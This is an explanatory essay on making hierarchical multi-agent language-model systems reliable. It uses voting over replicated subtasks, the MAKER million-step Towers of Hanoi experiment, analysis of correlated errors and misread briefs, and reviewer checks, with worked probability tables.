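Suppose a job has 64 subtasks, an agent gets a subtask wrong 10 per cent of the time, and one wrong subtask spoils the product. With one agent per subtask, the chance that every subtask is right is 0.9^64, or about 0.1 per cent. If nine agents do each subtask and the parent takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong only when at least five of the nine are wrong, and the chance that every subtask is right rises to 94 per cent.

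| Agents per subtask | Agents in total | Chance that one majority is wrong | Chance of a clean product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 192 | 2.8% | 16% |
| 5 | 320 | 0.86% | 58% |
| 7 | 448 | 0.27% | 84% |
| 9 | 576 | 0.09% | 94% |
| 11 | 704 | 0.03% | 98% |

The vote has to come before the parts are joined. The same 576 agents could make nine complete products instead, but the chance that at least one had no errors would be only about 1 per cent. Voting on each part first keeps a single agent's error from spoiling a whole product, because the vote fails only if most of the agents get that part wrong.

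Replicas are backups, which Kremer treated as an exception to his rule that quantity cannot replace quality.

### Why larger trees need few extra replicas

Suppose n replicas answer a question, where n is odd, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Take any pattern of answers in which a majority, w of the n, are wrong. Its probability is p^w (1 − p)^(n − w). If p is below one half, this is less than [p(1 − p)]^(n/2), because wrong answers are less likely than right ones and the pattern has more of them. There are 2^n patterns altogether, so the chance of a wrong majority is less than

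[4p(1 − p)]^(n/2).

With L subtasks, the chance that any majority is wrong is at most L times as large. To keep it below some limit F, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 ln(L/F) / ln(1/[4p(1 − p)]).

The number of leaves appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of replicas needed grows slowly. When p is 10 per cent, quadrupling the number of leaves adds fewer than three replicas per subtask. The formula slightly overestimates the replicas needed, but an exact calculation shows the same slow growth. For a 95 per cent chance of a clean product, a job with 16 leaves needs 7 replicas of each subtask, a job with 64 needs 11, a job with 256 needs 13, and a job with a million needs 29.

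Each agent's reliability matters much more. If p is 40 per cent, a job with 64 leaves needs roughly 240 replicas of each leaf.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that the logarithm is unavoidable for one family of tasks with many stages. In these tasks, an early mistake leaves no later trace, and nobody tells the agents whether an answer is right. A perfect check of each stage removes the logarithm, because an agent can retry until it passes. In the example with 64 subtasks and a 10 per cent error rate, this takes about 71 attempts, compared with 704 agents when eleven vote on each subtask.

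The derivation also depends on independent errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes a similar system of small subtasks and votes, justifies this assumption by giving each replica a different random seed and varying how random its answers are. Neither measure helps when all the replicas share an ambiguous prompt. If replicas of a subtask all share one outcome 10 per cent of the time, then by Anchan and Sen's formula, voting cannot reduce a 10 per cent error rate below 1 per cent. A product with 64 such subtasks would be error-free at most 53 per cent of the time, however many replicas voted.

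### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as an intermediate stop, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Models working alone had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

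The system, called MAKER, used separate agents for every move. Each agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The agents were copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was not trained to reason at length before answering. The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, so it had almost no chance of completing the puzzle without a vote.

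MAKER did not fix the number of replicas in advance. It kept asking for answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k],

where k is the required lead. With one error per 1,000 votes, a lead of two would complete the whole puzzle about 35 per cent of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9 per cent of the time. As with a fixed number of replicas, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves.

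The run called the model at least three times for each move, or more than 3.1 million times in total. Few moves needed extra votes, so the first three calls per move accounted for nearly all the cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Giving each agent more moves would eventually have made voting impractical. An agent with 10,000 moves to make would get the whole sequence right only about once in 22,000 attempts, even if its error rate per move did not rise.

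Before counting votes, MAKER discarded answers longer than 750 tokens and answers in the wrong format. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong. These answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they made errors more likely to coincide. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong on many more moves when the system accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and discarding such answers reduced that number.

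Meyerson and colleagues also ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got no move wrong in both runs. This is weak evidence that its errors are independent, because each run probably contained only about ten errors.

One move needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers the paper prints for it, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk on its peg, when it was at the bottom. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but it showed this order only through an example. The mistake was therefore partly a misreading of the list, and a sentence explaining the order might have prevented it. The correct answer still won because enough replicas read the list correctly.

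The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Under the given strategy, each position has exactly one correct next move, so correct answers are identical and a program can count them. A program also filled in every prompt from a template, so no agent had to plan the work or write a brief. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article by Cognizant, whose lab led the research, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short computer program could also have solved the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether agents could carry out a very long task.

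Later evidence on dividing work so finely is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was less reliable when it did a whole chain of mathematics problems in one call than when it worked step by step, although the single call needed much less input. But in Santos's tax experiment, five workers with one step each did no better than two or three workers with several steps.

### Replicas inherit a misread brief

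In the running example, replicating the leaves protects only the 64 of the 84 handoffs that lead to them. If the agent above the leaves misreads "customers" as "former customers", all three copies of each leaf will study former customers, and the vote will not catch the error because the copies agree. Even if voting corrected every misreading by a leaf, the 20 handoffs above the leaves would limit the chance of a clean product to 82 per cent.

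To protect a brief, its sender has to give it to several children and compare what they do. If each child runs its own branch, this requires more extra agents nearer the top of the tree. Running three copies of a leaf takes two extra agents. For a second-level agent it takes ten, because each copy needs four leaves of its own, and for one of the top agent's children it takes 42.

The table compares several designs, assuming that agents independently misread 1 per cent of briefs, that the votes themselves are perfect, and that a vote on a branch succeeds only if at least two of its three copies contain no misreading.

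| What the tree does three times | Agent runs below the top agent | Chance of no misreading in the product |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 | 43% |
| Each leaf | 212 | 80% |
| Each second-level branch | 244 | 86% |
| Each top-level branch | 252 | 67% |
| Each reading of a brief, before anyone acts on it | 252 | 98% |
| Each branch, at every level | 1,884 | 99.8% |

Tripling the top-level branches takes more work than tripling the leaves but protects the result less. A top-level branch depends on 21 handoffs and is free of misreadings only 81 per cent of the time, so the parent often receives fewer than two clean copies. Tripling every branch at every level solves this, but the tripling compounds across the three layers, so the tree has 27 times as many leaves.

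Voting on the interpretation takes much less work than voting on the finished work. Three agents read each brief and state what they would do, and only the winning interpretation goes ahead. This adds two readings per handoff at any level of the tree. The figure of 252 runs overstates the work involved, because reading a brief takes less effort than completing a subtask.

Meyerson and colleagues tried something similar for multiplying large numbers. Agents proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and other agents voted on the proposals before work on the pieces began. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and was about 95 per cent accurate with six-digit numbers. Plans for a market report are harder to compare, because two good plans may divide the work differently. A parent could instead ask each reader a specific question, such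 as whether "customers" includes former customers, and count the answers.

Extra readers cannot correct a brief that misleads all of them. If each of the 21 parents has a 1 per cent chance of writing such a brief, the chance that none does is 81 per cent, however many agents read each brief. To guard against this, several agents can write the brief, or the parent can check how its children understood it. Extra readers also cannot correct a misleading brief from the person to the top agent. Running the tree three times would take 170 extra agents, whereas asking the top agent to explain its understanding before it starts would take one short exchange.

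### Work that cannot be voted on

Two good designs or chapters are rarely identical, so a parent usually cannot count votes on them. It can ask a reviewer to look for mistakes instead. If the reviewer catches a share c of misreadings and the agents correct them, the error rate per handoff falls from ε to ε(1 − c). The chance of a product without misreadings becomes

[1 − ε(1 − c)]^E.

For the tree with 84 handoffs, this gives:

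| Share of misreadings that reviewers catch | If agents misread 1% of briefs | If agents misread 6.1% of briefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 66% | 7% |
| 90% | 92% | 60% |

The second error rate is the main estimate in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*. At that rate, the product still has a 40 per cent chance of containing a misreading even if reviewers catch nine out of ten.

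A second reviewer helps if it misses errors independently of the first. Two such reviewers who each catch half the misreadings will together catch 75 per cent. If agents misread 1 per cent of briefs, adding the second reviewer raises the tree's chance of success from 66 to 81 per cent. Four reviewers would raise it to almost 95 per cent.

Reviewing can also take less work than replication. Suppose a reviewer checks the result of each handoff, and the tree repeats the whole branch below any misreading. With 84 handoffs and a 1 per cent error rate, perfect reviewers would add 84 reviews and about two extra agent runs per job. If they also rejected 5 per cent of good results, the tree would need about 11 more runs. Checking an agent's interpretation before it delegates would avoid most of this repeated work.

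A reviewer need not check every step of a long subtask. Zhao and colleagues derive the best interval between checks from the work a check takes and the chance of an error, for an agent that must redo the work since the previous check whenever it fails one. For example, suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, and a check takes as much work as a step and finds every error. Checking after each step about doubles the work the subtask would take without errors or checks. Checking every ten steps adds only 22 per cent, while checking every 100 steps multiplies the work by 2.8 because the agent has to repeat so much of it.

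A reviewer catches fewer misreadings if it relies on the same faulty brief. Suppose it normally catches 90 per cent, but half of all misreadings come from ambiguous wording that the reviewer misunderstands in the same way. It catches only 45 per cent, and the tree avoids misreadings 63 per cent of the time instead of 92. If every misreading comes from such wording, the reviewer catches none, the tree's chance of avoiding misreadings stays at 43 per cent, and a second reviewer with the same brief would not help.

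A reviewer may also be too low in the tree to catch some mistakes. If reviewers compare each leaf's work only with that leaf's brief, they cannot detect a mistake that an agent higher up wrote into the brief. Catching 90 per cent of the leaves' own misreadings would raise the chance of a product with no misreadings to 77 per cent, and catching all of them would raise it to 82 per cent, the same as perfect replication. A reviewer needs the earlier briefs too, and preferably the person's original request, to catch inherited mistakes.

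Comparing parts with each other can reveal some misreadings without a separate review of each part. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses checks that cover several parts at once, such as whether a group of steps in a proof fits together. A reliable check that passes clears every part in the group, but one that fails identifies the faulty part only when the others are already known to be right.

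The theory assumes that a check never approves a wrong part, and it leaves out mistakes that several agents share. Both limits matter when agents misinterpret a request. Comparing the chapters of a market report could reveal that one writer studied former customers while the others studied current ones. But if the manager had misread the request and briefed all four writers on former customers, the chapters would agree and the comparison would not reveal the error.
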